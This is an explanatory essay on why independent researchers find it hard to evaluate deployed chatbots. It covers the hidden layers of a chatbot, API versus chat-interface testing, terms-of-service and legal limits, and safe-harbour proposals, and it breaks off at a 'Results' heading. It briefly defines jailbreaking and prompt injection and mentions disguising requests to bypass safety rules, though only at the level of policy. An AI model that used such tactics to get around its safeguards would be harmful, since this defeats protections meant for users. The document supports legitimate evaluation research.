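# Why academic evaluators cannot directly test deployed AI systems, and why model cards often do not fill the gap

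## How a chatbot answer is produced, and who tests it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a language model inside a larger piece of software. The model is a trained network that turns input text into output text. The company adds hidden instructions, a mechanism for choosing between models, a store of facts about the user, search tools and filters. The deployed system is the whole product that people open on their phones. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week. However, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often gather their evidence through an application programming interface (API) instead. An API is a paid channel through which a developer's program sends text to a model and gets text back.

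University researchers rarely test chatbot products at scale. Anyone can open an account, type a question and publish the reply, but terms of service, usage limits, undisclosed settings and frequent revisions hinder systematic testing, which involves asking thousands of questions under known conditions by a method that other researchers can repeat. Developers do test, and they publish the results in documents known as model cards and system cards, but these often describe a model, or an earlier version of it, instead of the product as the public uses it.

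### From question to answer in a chat interface

Suppose a user types, "I've had a tight feeling in my chest since dinner. Can it wait until morning?" Wang and colleagues, who compared the three chatbots with the corresponding APIs, divide the path from such a question to its answer into nine layers. The order is only roughly chronological, since a real system may loop back, for example when it sends a search result to the model for a second pass.

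The question enters through a text box, and the app may process it before sending it on. The company's servers then identify the account and route the message, and the user's subscription can affect which model answers. According to OpenAI, free users and Go subscribers who choose the "Think" setting get the model GPT-5.6 Luna, not GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder, a technology news site, described an optional "Auto" function in ChatGPT that switches from a quick mode to a slower reasoning mode when it detects a more complex question. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some topics, and gave cybersecurity as an example of a risky area. These safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. New models also reach customers in stages. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* says that GPT-6 Astra is rolling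 out gradually and that availability can differ between Chat, Work and Codex. Companies may also assign accounts to experimental groups without telling the account holders.

The information the system holds about the user comes next: custom instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, and memory from past conversations. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 state that memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans but excludes topics such as health unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics. That setting could determine whether an answer takes a user's heart condition into account.

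The company also places its own instructions, the system prompt, before the user's words. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt for the Claude apps provides information such as the current date and encourages certain behaviours. The company updates this prompt periodically, but the updates do not apply to the API. A version for Claude Opus 5, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), opens with information about the company's products in case the user asks about them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic publishes current and past prompts for its consumer apps, but none for Claude Cowork or Claude Code, its tools for office work and programming. Wang and colleagues had to use publicly circulating copies of the companies' prompts in their experiments, and warned that these might be incomplete or out of date.

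The model then writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, under settings that the company has chosen. For every candidate token *i* the network computes a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities before drawing one token at random:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

*T* is the temperature. When it is close to zero, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token, and higher values make it more likely to pick others. A related setting, top-*p*, restricts the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Many current models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. Because the draw is random, two people who type the same words about chest pain can receive different advice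 even if every other layer is identical.

All this runs on hardware shared among millions of requests, with its own schedulers, caches and rate limits. The user cannot see this layer, though it may affect the answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, report that evaluators have encountered providers that swap in weaker or quantized models when overloaded, without notification. (A quantized model stores its weights, the numbers set in training, at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run.) The name on the screen also does not identify the checkpoint, the exact saved version of the weights that produced the reply.

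The model may use tools, such as a web search for current advice on chest pain, and the results become part of its input. The app then adds formatting and citations to the model's raw output, and may filter or alter the text, before the user sees it.

### The same question through an API

A researcher who asks about chest pain through the API writes a short program that names a model, sends the sentence and receives raw text. The table follows the nine layers described by Wang and colleagues.

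| Layer | In the chat interface | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Text box, possible preprocessing | The researcher writes the whole request |
| Account and routing | Plan, experimental group and router may select the model | The researcher names a model; unannounced substitution remains possible |
| User context | Custom instructions, history, memory | Empty unless the researcher supplies it |
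| Company instructions | Hidden system prompt | None by default; the researcher may write one |
| Sampling and reasoning | Company's settings | The researcher sets those that the company exposes |
| Serving hardware | Hidden | Hidden, and possibly under different policies |
| Checkpoint | Hidden behind a product name | Hidden behind an API name |
| Tools | May start automatically | Off unless the researcher requests them |
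| Output | Formatting, citations, possible filters | Raw text, though earlier filtering remains possible |

For many scientific purposes, the API setup in the right-hand column works better. A researcher who wants to know whether a model understands the warning signs of a heart attack has good reason to remove memory and web search, and can ask the same question a thousand times overnight. But the result may not hold for the app. To imitate the app, the researcher must rebuild the missing layers from outside, partly by guesswork, and even choosing the model takes some guessing. Wang and colleagues matched "GPT 5.3 Instant" in ChatGPT with an API model called "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" based on names and public documentation. They could not verify that the two were the same checkpoint, which they listed as a central limitation. Answers to identical questions scored on average 3.4 percentage points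 higher through the API than in the apps.

The layers also affect one another, so understanding each one separately may not be enough. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined support chatbot at a company. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, which triggers an intervention plan. Given the plan, the model writes a therapeutic reply, while the company files a formal report. A test of the model alone would find its reply reasonable for the input it received, because the error, if there was one, occurred before the input reached the model.

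Neumann and Singh argue that audits mostly examine either the model in isolation or the finished application as a closed box, and so miss the components in between, which Wang and colleagues call the middle layers. Users see only the final answer, and Neumann and Singh accept that testing the finished application captures that outcome. But they argue that it doesn't explain how the outcome came about, and hence who should repair it. Such testing is enough for warning the public, but the cause matters for repairing the product or predicting how it will behave after its next revision. Their argument is conceptual and the support chatbot is a thought experiment, so it shows how such errors could arise but doesn't measure how often they do.

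### Levels of access

The standard terms for a tester's level of access come from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapts and extends them. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs to a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access lets the tester examine the full system, including its weights and its internal activity as it runs, and train it further. Many levels of access fall between these two, such as seeing the probabilities from which the software draws each token. Outside-the-box access, a term the paper introduces, gives the tester information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

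Researchers' use of these access labels is not entirely consistent, so readers cannot tell from a label alone what an evaluator could do. Casper and colleagues treat further training of the model as part of white-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues list custom training under outside-the-box access, along with "helpful-only" models, which have minimal safety mitigations.

By these definitions, the chat interface and the ordinary API both offer black-box access, apart from a few internal readings available through the API. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box tester cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. For example, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health, the health interface within ChatGPT, a description of a person with suicidal thoughts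 and an identified method. A crisis notice appeared in all 16 runs when the description contained only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also contained laboratory values and vital signs. A black-box tester can establish this pattern but cannot determine whether it originates in a filter, a router or the model.

White-box access to the model would not answer that question either if the notice comes from software outside the model. Neumann and Singh similarly point out that the infrastructure around a model can stay opaque even when anyone can download its weights. Some of the kinds of access that Brundage and colleagues list are more useful for studying a deployed system: production versions of the model with all safeguards in place, routing rules, system prompts and system logs. Hardly any of these require the developer to hand over the weights.

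### Four kinds of tester

The developer has access to every layer and decides what to publish. It mainly uses the model card, which describes a model's intended uses, tests and limits, and the system card, which should also cover safeguards and deployment. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies use the two names loosely, so a model card may discuss the surrounding system and a system card may discuss only the model. Casper and colleagues class a model card as outside-the-box information, but less informative than full documentation of training and testing. A card can also become outdated. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, changed how Claude's memory treats health topics on 25 August, and dated a system prompt for the model 9 November. A card written for the July launch could not have included tests of the later memory behaviour or system prompt.

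A contracted evaluator works with the developer's permission and under its terms. The best-known examples are METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of pilots with API-level testing, limited internal documentation, some access to models' written reasoning, helpful-only versions and one staff interview. This is more access than any customer gets, but still far from a view of all nine layers. Each contract is separate and seldom made public, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

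Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, sometimes with deeper access. They have found safety problems that the developers then addressed. But Brundage and colleagues say that outside access generally depends on the developer's discretion. How much the public learns from such tests depends on what the tester and the developer have agreed.

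Academic evaluators have no contract with the developer and no legal power over it, so they can publish without the company's approval but have little more access than a paying customer. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a chapter of a US government report on AI accountability, says that researchers can run adversarial tests on public-facing systems without special access, but that full assurance will often require the company's cooperation. It also lists the legal risks to researchers, including claims that they broke a contract or circumvented terms of service. Wang and colleagues, who automated a browser to question the chatbots, caution that terms of service may restrict this method even for research.

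The study of ChatGPT Health shows what an academic team can and cannot test. The team wrote 39 clinical scenarios, each with and without objective data such as test results, and varied the patient's race, gender and two other details in 16 combinations, for a total of 1,248 prompts. Between 9 and 11 January 2026, five team members entered the prompts through the product's ordinary web interface, starting a new conversation for each one. When a description of chest pain pointed to a tear in the aorta, the product recommended the emergency department in all 32 runs. In the two milder heart scenarios, chest pain on exertion and harmless palpitations, it never recommended too little care but recommended too much in 22 of 64 runs.

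Newspapers reported a worse result, in which the product underrated the urgency in 33 of 64 emergency runs (51.6%). That figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. It excludes the clear-cut emergencies, including the torn aorta, none of which the product underrated. The team could neither choose the model nor adjust its settings. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that the company continuously updates the model. Such updates may prevent later researchers from repeating the January test on the same system.

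Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), working in Sydney, could not access any version of ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. To check the finding, they sent 60 of the released case descriptions to six other models through APIs, as they report in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. With the original wording, the models' answers fell within the accepted range 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same descriptions. The similar rates are some evidence that the API models were a fair stand-in for overall accuracy, although an average over 60 cases can hide opposite errors on individual ones.

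Fraile Navarro and colleagues mainly criticized the design of the questions. The original prompt demanded a single letter from A to D and barred the chatbot from asking anything back. When six models accessed through APIs could instead answer a patient-style message in free text, their rate of underrating the urgency of the four emergency descriptions rose from 17% to 50%. All of the free-text errors were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as too slow. The researchers ran this test only on the API models, and they had to rely on data released by the first team for every figure on ChatGPT Health itself.

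## Testing a chatbot through its own interface

The most direct way to learn how a chatbot responds to customers is to use it as a customer would. The researcher opens an account, asks questions and records the answers. This tests the app with the company's hidden instructions, routing and filters in place, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which API model matches it. But a careful person can enter only about a hundred questions a day, and the companies restrict the software that could enter thousands.

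### By hand and by program

The five members of Ramaswamy's team who typed questions into ChatGPT Health each entered about 83 per day. Manual testing takes no special software, and a human tester can react to an answer as a patient would, by objecting, adding a detail or asking again. But the work is monotonous, and a tester may skip a case or record an answer under the wrong case without noticing. Pasting prompts can also change the test. Wang and colleagues found that one chatbot interface converted pasted prompts of several paragraphs into file attachments, so the model received a document instead of the intended message.

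The alternative is browser automation, in which a program operates the website. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a person first logged in to each account. The program then opened a new conversation, selected the model, typed the question and checked the page twice a second until the interface showed that the answer was complete. It saved the whole page. A second program later picked out the answer and removed buttons, citation controls and other interface elements before scoring. Because the team kept the pages, it could rescore the answers without asking the questions again.

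An automated test also has to distinguish a chatbot declining to answer from a website blocking the program. Wang and colleagues counted refusals as answers, since a user would have seen them, but ended the session when a site blocked automation. They wrote six collection programs for the three companies' products. A company can unintentionally break such a program by redesigning its chat page, and Wang and colleagues describe interface audits as brittle and difficult to reproduce.

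### How long a test takes

Large failures show up in small samples. Sixteen runs of each version were enough for Ramaswamy and colleagues to catch the vanishing crisis notice in ChatGPT Health. Smaller differences take far more work. Suppose that a chatbot answers about 85% of questions correctly and a researcher wants to detect a gap of *d* between two versions of it. For an 80% chance of finding the gap at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of independent answers needed on each side is roughly

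*n* ≈ 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

If *p* = 0.85 and *d* = 0.034, which is the average gap Wang and colleagues found between the apps and the APIs, then *n* is about 1,700. Asking the app and the API the same questions lowers *n*, but one person would still need much longer than a few days to type them all.

Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating the rate with any precision would take many times more.

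Wang and colleagues limited their program to 150 queries in any three-hour window and paused it for two hours whenever they hit a company's rate limit. They did this to respect the companies' limits, avoid burdening the servers and set off fewer bot alarms. Their test set had 1,458 items: 858 questions on general ability and 200 each on social bias, factual knowledge and the tendency to side with the user in a moral dispute. They asked every item five times, for a total of 7,290 prompts per system. The table shows how long this would take at the program's cap and at the pace of Ramaswamy's five typists (416 prompts a day).

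| Test | Prompts | Program at 50 an hour | Five people typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, the items used | 7,290 | 146 hours | 18 days |
| Seven systems in sequence, the items used | 51,030 | 43 days | 123 days |
| One system, the full general-ability suite | 143,295 | 119 days | 344 days |

The last row shows why the researchers did not use all 28,659 items in the suite of six general-ability tests. They used a published selection of the most informative 3% instead. For social bias, they drew 200 questions at random from 58,492 and got three about disability and two about religion. A sample like that can support an average over all kinds of bias, but reveals almost nothing about how a chatbot treats disabled or religious people.

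The program's times are based on a separate cap for each system, which the paper does not specify. A single cap cannot have covered the whole study, because it would have allowed only about 1,200 prompts a day. On 24 May 2026, three systems answered 1,395 prompts, since each completed the 93 items of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, five times. The cap may have applied to each account, in which case the five ChatGPT accounts could have finished one system in about 29 hours, and the three Claude accounts would have needed about 146 hours for their three systems. Either way, the times are minimums because they exclude pauses, failed answers and repairs to the program. The actual collection ran from 6 March to 24 May.

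### What the companies' terms forbid

More accounts or a faster program would shorten the work, but the companies' contracts with their users restrict both. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, customers may not circumvent rate limits or "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", where output means whatever the chatbot produces. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which are covered by a separate contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*. It similarly bars customers from extracting data by any method "other than as permitted through the APIs".

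Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 8 October, prohibit access "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", except with an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission. For automated testing, both companies therefore direct researchers to the API, which lacks the layers the researchers wanted to test.

Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 30 July, are worded more narrowly. They prohibit automated access to content "in violation of the machine-readable instructions on our web pages". These instructions are files that list which parts of a site programs should not access, so whether a program may use a given page depends partly on what the file contains at the time.

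Google is stricter about what a tester may type. Its terms list "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" as abuse, except within the company's own safety and bug testing programmes. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its safety rules, and prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the chatbot will read. OpenAI also forbids users to bypass protective measures or safety mitigations. These clauses apply to manual testing as much as to automated testing. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison has to ask it, perhaps disguising the request in several ways, so the company receives the same messages that a poisoner would send.

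One clause in Anthropic's terms could restrict publishing a test's results as well as running the test. It bars conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms". Taken literally, that could include publishing an accurate paper about a dangerous answer from the chatbot. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used the clause in this way, but a university lawyer would have to consider the possibility.

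The terms also complicate any study that compares different kinds of user. OpenAI and Anthropic both require correct registration details and forbid customers to share an account, and Google treats creating fake accounts as deception. A team that opens one account as a retired farmer and another as a city student, to compare the advice they get, may break these terms just by opening the accounts. None of the three companies' restrictions contains a general exception for academic research.

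### Detection and suspension

Companies enforce these rules partly with software. They limit the number of messages, which slows everyone down, and try to tell people from programs using puzzles, device recognition or filters for unusual traffic. According to a help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, automated systems and human reviewers look for attempts to produce dangerous material or get past safety protections. Google notifies users when it confirms a violation. After repeated violations, it may restrict the person's use of its AI products, their Google account, or both.

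That account may also hold the researcher's email and files, so a banned researcher can lose far more than access to one chatbot. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or delete an account if it determines that the holder broke its terms or that their use could cause risk or harm to the company, its users or anyone else. All three companies let users appeal. Google also promises to give notice and a chance to respond before it acts, where reasonably possible. An appeal may restore the account, but a study whose conversations stopped halfway through a planned sequence may have to start again.

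At least one company has banned a user who exposed faults in its product. In January 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney had shut down Southen's account after he published his first results, and it banned others he opened to continue the work. Southen was testing for copyright infringement and used no automation. This case involves one tester and an image generator, so it does not show how often companies ban testers. There is also no record of researchers who were deterred from testing at all.

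### An attempt with simulated patients

*Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find out whether health chatbots give different advice to different patients. The researchers, mainly from universities and hospitals in the United States and Canada, ran into the limits on questions and the risk of company action discussed above, along with several other obstacles. They were particularly interested in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view when it should correct it. They cite experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which a single sycophantic exchange left people more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair a quarrel and more trusting of the model. A patient who hopes that chest pain is only indigestion could be dangerously reassured by such a conversation.

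The researchers invented patients who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances. They turned psychologists' questionnaires on attitudes to vaccination and reproduction into conversations of several turns. They planned to hold these conversations in the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces and see whether the answers varied with the patient. They describe five barriers to doing this.

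Plain factual questions drew much the same answer whoever asked, perhaps because the products rely on standard safety wording for common medical topics. But patients disclose fears, push back and ask again, and a chatbot may give way only at the third or fourth turn. A questionnaire about vaccine attitudes is poorly suited to making a chatbot give way. The researchers concluded that a useful test might need, for instance, a patient who repeatedly plays down chest pain while the tester watches whether the chatbot becomes more insistent or more reassuring.

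The researchers also could not construct the patients properly, because they did not know what information about a user the model receives. The interfaces do not show whether an answer depends on the user's location, cookies, past conversations, device or subscription, and the researchers could not always reset a session to a clean state. If two accounts received different advice, the cause might have been deliberate personalisation, a safety filter or ordinary randomness in the output.

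Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing through the browser. The API could not replace the browser for a study of personalisation, because personal details might reach the model through parts of the product that the API leaves out.

The fourth barrier was scoring. An answer can contain no false statement and still reassure too much, omit a warning or endorse a patient's distrust of doctors. Human reviewers can notice these problems, but their judgements are hard to standardise. Another language model could score thousands of answers quickly, but a model trained to be agreeable may give agreeable answers high marks. Finally, the products changed, and the researchers had no version number to record. Researchers running a drug trial specify the formulation and dose, but those studying chatbots often cannot specify the equivalent, so a second team may be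 unable to tell whether it is testing the same product.

Gorijavolu and colleagues report obstacles to testing but no measured effect. They do not name the chatbots they tried, say how many conversations they held or give any rate of sycophancy. In the abstract, they state that stable factual answers masked sycophancy that emerged over several turns, but in the body of the paper they say only that it may emerge this way, and they give no example. The study is a first-hand account of why one group could not find out whether health chatbots treat patients unequally, and it is not evidence that they do.

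Two of the five barriers, choosing the questions and scoring the answers, would apply equally to testing through the API. The technical barrier also looks lower given that Wang and colleagues collected about 102,000 scored answers, roughly half of them through the apps. But they asked questions with short, checkable answers and switched off memory and chat history, while Gorijavolu and colleagues wanted to study long conversations with the personal features turned on. Gorijavolu and colleagues' conclusion that no reliable framework exists for independently evaluating health chatbots in ordinary use is fair for that kind of study but too broad for simpler ones.

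### The position under US law

Breaking a company's terms is not necessarily illegal. Gorijavolu and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on web scraping, note that it is generally a contract matter. The company may close the account, block the network address, send a letter demanding that the researcher stop, or sue. A lawsuit could still be expensive. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover the company's losses from a breach, including reasonable legal fees. OpenAI and Google place a narrower duty on businesses and organisations, which could include a university, to cover the cost of claims that other parties bring.

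The criminal risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against entering a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive did not matter. By the same reasoning, a researcher with a valid account does not exceed their access by asking a chatbot questions for a purpose the company dislikes. But the Court left open whether written terms, or only technical barriers, can limit what a user is authorised to access.

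In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, concluded that a company that collected public profiles had probably not acted without authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A lower court later found that the company had nevertheless breached LinkedIn's user agreement. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had violated the Act by continuing to enter Facebook's systems after Facebook told it in writing to stop. Chatbots resemble the Facebook case more than the LinkedIn one, because most of their features require an account. A researcher who continues after a demand to stop, or forces a way past a technical block, is therefore in a much weaker legal position than one who has only broken the terms of service.

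In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting software flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Security research looks for ways to break into a system, so a study of whether a chatbot gives poorer medical advice to some patients doesn't obviously qualify. The policy also doesn't bind companies, which can bring civil claims under the same Act.

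Copyright law adds a smaller risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, grants exemptions, including one for good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, researchers requested another for testing AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour, and the Librarian refused. The Office reasoned that the obstacles they described came mainly from the companies' terms and control over accounts, which an exemption from section 1201 would not remove. The refusal does not make such research illegal, and typing an ordinary question into a chat box does not circumvent a lock, but the research will have no specific exemption until at least the next round, due in 2027.

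### The companies' reasons

The companies have reasons for these rules besides avoiding criticism. A company cannot tell from the prompts alone whether someone trying 500 ways to extract instructions for a poison is a professor or a criminal. If the terms excused anyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would claim it too. A published jailbreak can also help people who would not have found it on their own, which is why Anthropic, according to CyberScoop, asks researchers to coordinate with it on when they disclose a flaw.

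Companies worry that a rival will ask a chatbot many questions and train its own model on the answers, which costs far less than starting from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using output to build competing models, and Google forbids using it to develop machine learning models in general. A ban on automated collection helps prevent copying before the company can know what the collector intends. Automated traffic also uses computing power that customers need, and a tester who probes memory features or connected accounts might see another person's data.

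These concerns apply more to some studies than to others. Server load is a weak objection to a study like that of Wang and colleagues, whose program averaged 50 prompts an hour per system while ChatGPT's users were sending billions a day. The study also used newly created accounts and no sensitive or private data. Most of its items called for a letter, a number or a short verdict, which would be of little use in training a rival model, though longer medical or legal conversations would be more useful. Misuse is the strongest of the four concerns. A company cannot easily tell good faith from bad from the prompts alone, so it needs to know something about the person or how the study is conducted.

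In the policy memo *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that the present arrangement is itself dangerous, because companies implicitly threaten to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws and so discourage the research that would reveal whether their products are safe. The rules also burden university researchers more than criminals, who can open another account under a false name when they lose one. Researchers have to satisfy an ethics board, publish their methods and put their names on the results.

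### The safe harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, had already proposed a remedy. It reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. Some promised not to sue people who reported conventional security flaws, but these promises mostly did not cover research on what the models produce, such as harmful instructions or biased answers. Researchers whose accounts were suspended could not count on an explanation.

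The proposal asks companies to make two promises, one legal and one technical. The legal promise is not to sue over safety research that researchers conduct in good faith and report under agreed disclosure rules. Software companies have made similar promises to security researchers for years, and a company gives up little by making this one, because it can still sue anyone who breaks the rules. The technical promise is not to suspend accounts for such research. This is harder to keep, because an automated system may close an account over questions about poisons long before anyone asks why the user wrote them, so the company needs to know in advance which accounts to exempt.

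But if the company chooses which researchers to exempt from suspension, it can favour those friendly to it. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, and that suspended researchers should have a transparent way to appeal. Even then, researchers may not be testing the product as the public receives it, because outsiders cannot check that the company treats an account marked as a researcher's like any other.

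Since 2024 the legal half has made more progress. On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any organisation can adopt. Participants agree not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim. CyberScoop named no AI developer among the participants when it reported the launch, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research through their own programmes. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for instance, defines good-faith research as testing for the sole purpose of finding a vulnerability to report. Estimating how often Claude gives unsafe medical advice, and publishing the figure whatever it is, does not fit that definition well. Google's exception for adversarial prompting likewise applies only inside its own testing programmes.

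The closest thing to a promise of both access and protection from retaliation is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Under its measure on monitoring models after release, signatories agree to give a number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing or publishing. This protection applies only if the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not disrupting the service and following the company's disclosure policy.

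This promise may not help a researcher who simply opens a ChatGPT account much, because it protects the evaluators to whom a company gives access under the measure. According to the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the code, the commitments concern models that pose systemic risk "and not AI systems", although companies should consider the software around a model when assessing its risks. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban on automatic extraction as its terms for the rest of the world.

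## Benchmark scores through the API and in the chatbot

Even without the companies' restrictions on testing chatbots, most researchers would choose the API. They mainly test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A program can run a benchmark through an API in minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Chat*, the developer page for one of ChatGPT's models, lists $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Customers in the second of five paid tiers may send 450,000 tokens a minute. If a question averages 1,000 tokens and a reply 200, the 7,290 prompts that Wang and colleagues put to each system would cost about $33 and take about 20 minutes. The same prompts take a day or more through the chat interface.

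The API also gives researchers more control. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide for psychologists who ask models to rate words, warns that chat users often cannot adjust the model's settings and that earlier questions in a session influence later ratings. According to *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), researchers nearly always run benchmarks through an API or on their own device, one question at a time, on a model with no memory of earlier questions.

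*(Chat)GPT v BERT* (2024) reports that evaluators once typically used ChatGPT's website rather than the API. The website was free and older than the official API. Early evidence did not settle which of the two scored higher. The study gave GPT-3.5 pairs of passages through both and asked whether a word had the same meaning in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the API averaged 0.61 on recent tweets and the website 0.55. On historical texts, the API averaged 0.67 and the website 0.64. But the website's averages include a version of the test with many worked examples, which the researchers did not run through the API. Without that version, the API's lead on tweets shrinks to 0.04, and the website leads by 0.01 on historical texts. *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) reports developers' general impression that the website did better.

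### How the comparison worked

Wang and colleagues at Stanford University believe their study, published in September 2026, is the first large controlled comparison of benchmark scores through the API and in the chatbot. They wanted to measure context validity, meaning whether a result from one setting holds in another. A benchmark with realistic questions and a realistic task can still lack context validity if the product people use behaves differently from the model the researchers tested.

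The researchers tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT; Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude; and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. For each question, their program opened API and chatbot sessions, waited until all of them were ready, and then submitted the question to every session within seconds. This reduced the risk of mistaking the effect of an update between two tests for a difference between the API and the chatbot. They spread the five runs of each question across their accounts.

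Wang and colleagues tried to hold four of the nine layers constant. They sent identical plain text, switched off memory and chat history, disabled tools and stripped the formatting from the answers before scoring. They controlled routing only partly, by using one network and one subscription plan per company. In separate experiments, they varied the company's instructions and the sampling and reasoning settings. They could not observe the serving hardware or the checkpoint.

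One of these controls depended on Gemini following an instruction. Its website had no switch for web search, so every Gemini prompt on both routes began with a request not to search. The paper also describes opening a new chat for every question, but according to an appendix, the main runs of one benchmark sent all 200 questions in a single session, with the earlier ones still in the conversation history. This probably made little difference, because a repeat with fresh chats gave almost the same scores for the two systems tested: 83.1% against 84.0% for Claude Haiku and 93.7% against 93.9% for GPT 5.3 Instant.

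### How the study measured the gap

The main measure is accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly. Wang and colleagues estimated the gap in accuracy with a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that allows for the fact that some benchmarks, systems and questions produce more correct answers than others:

*y* = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*x* + *b<sub>j</sub>* + *g<sub>j</sub>x* + *u<sub>k</sub>* + *v<sub>l</sub>* + ε

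Here *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *x* is 1 for the API and 0 for the chatbot. β<sub>0</sub> is the chatbots' baseline accuracy and β<sub>1</sub> is the average advantage of the API. The terms *b<sub>j</sub>*, *u<sub>k</sub>* and *v<sub>l</sub>* adjust for how easy benchmark *j* is, how strong system *k* is and how easy question *l* is. The term *g<sub>j</sub>* lets the API's advantage vary by benchmark, and ε is the remaining variation.

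Test-retest agreement measures consistency as the chance that two runs of the same question on the same route are both right or both wrong. Five runs make ten pairs, so if a chatbot gets a question right four times out of five, six of the ten pairs agree and agreement on that question is 60%. Two different wrong answers also count as agreement.

The third measure, Spearman's rank correlation, compares the order of the systems on the two routes. With no ties, it is

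ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the number of places a system moves between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, 0 that the two orders are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

### Results

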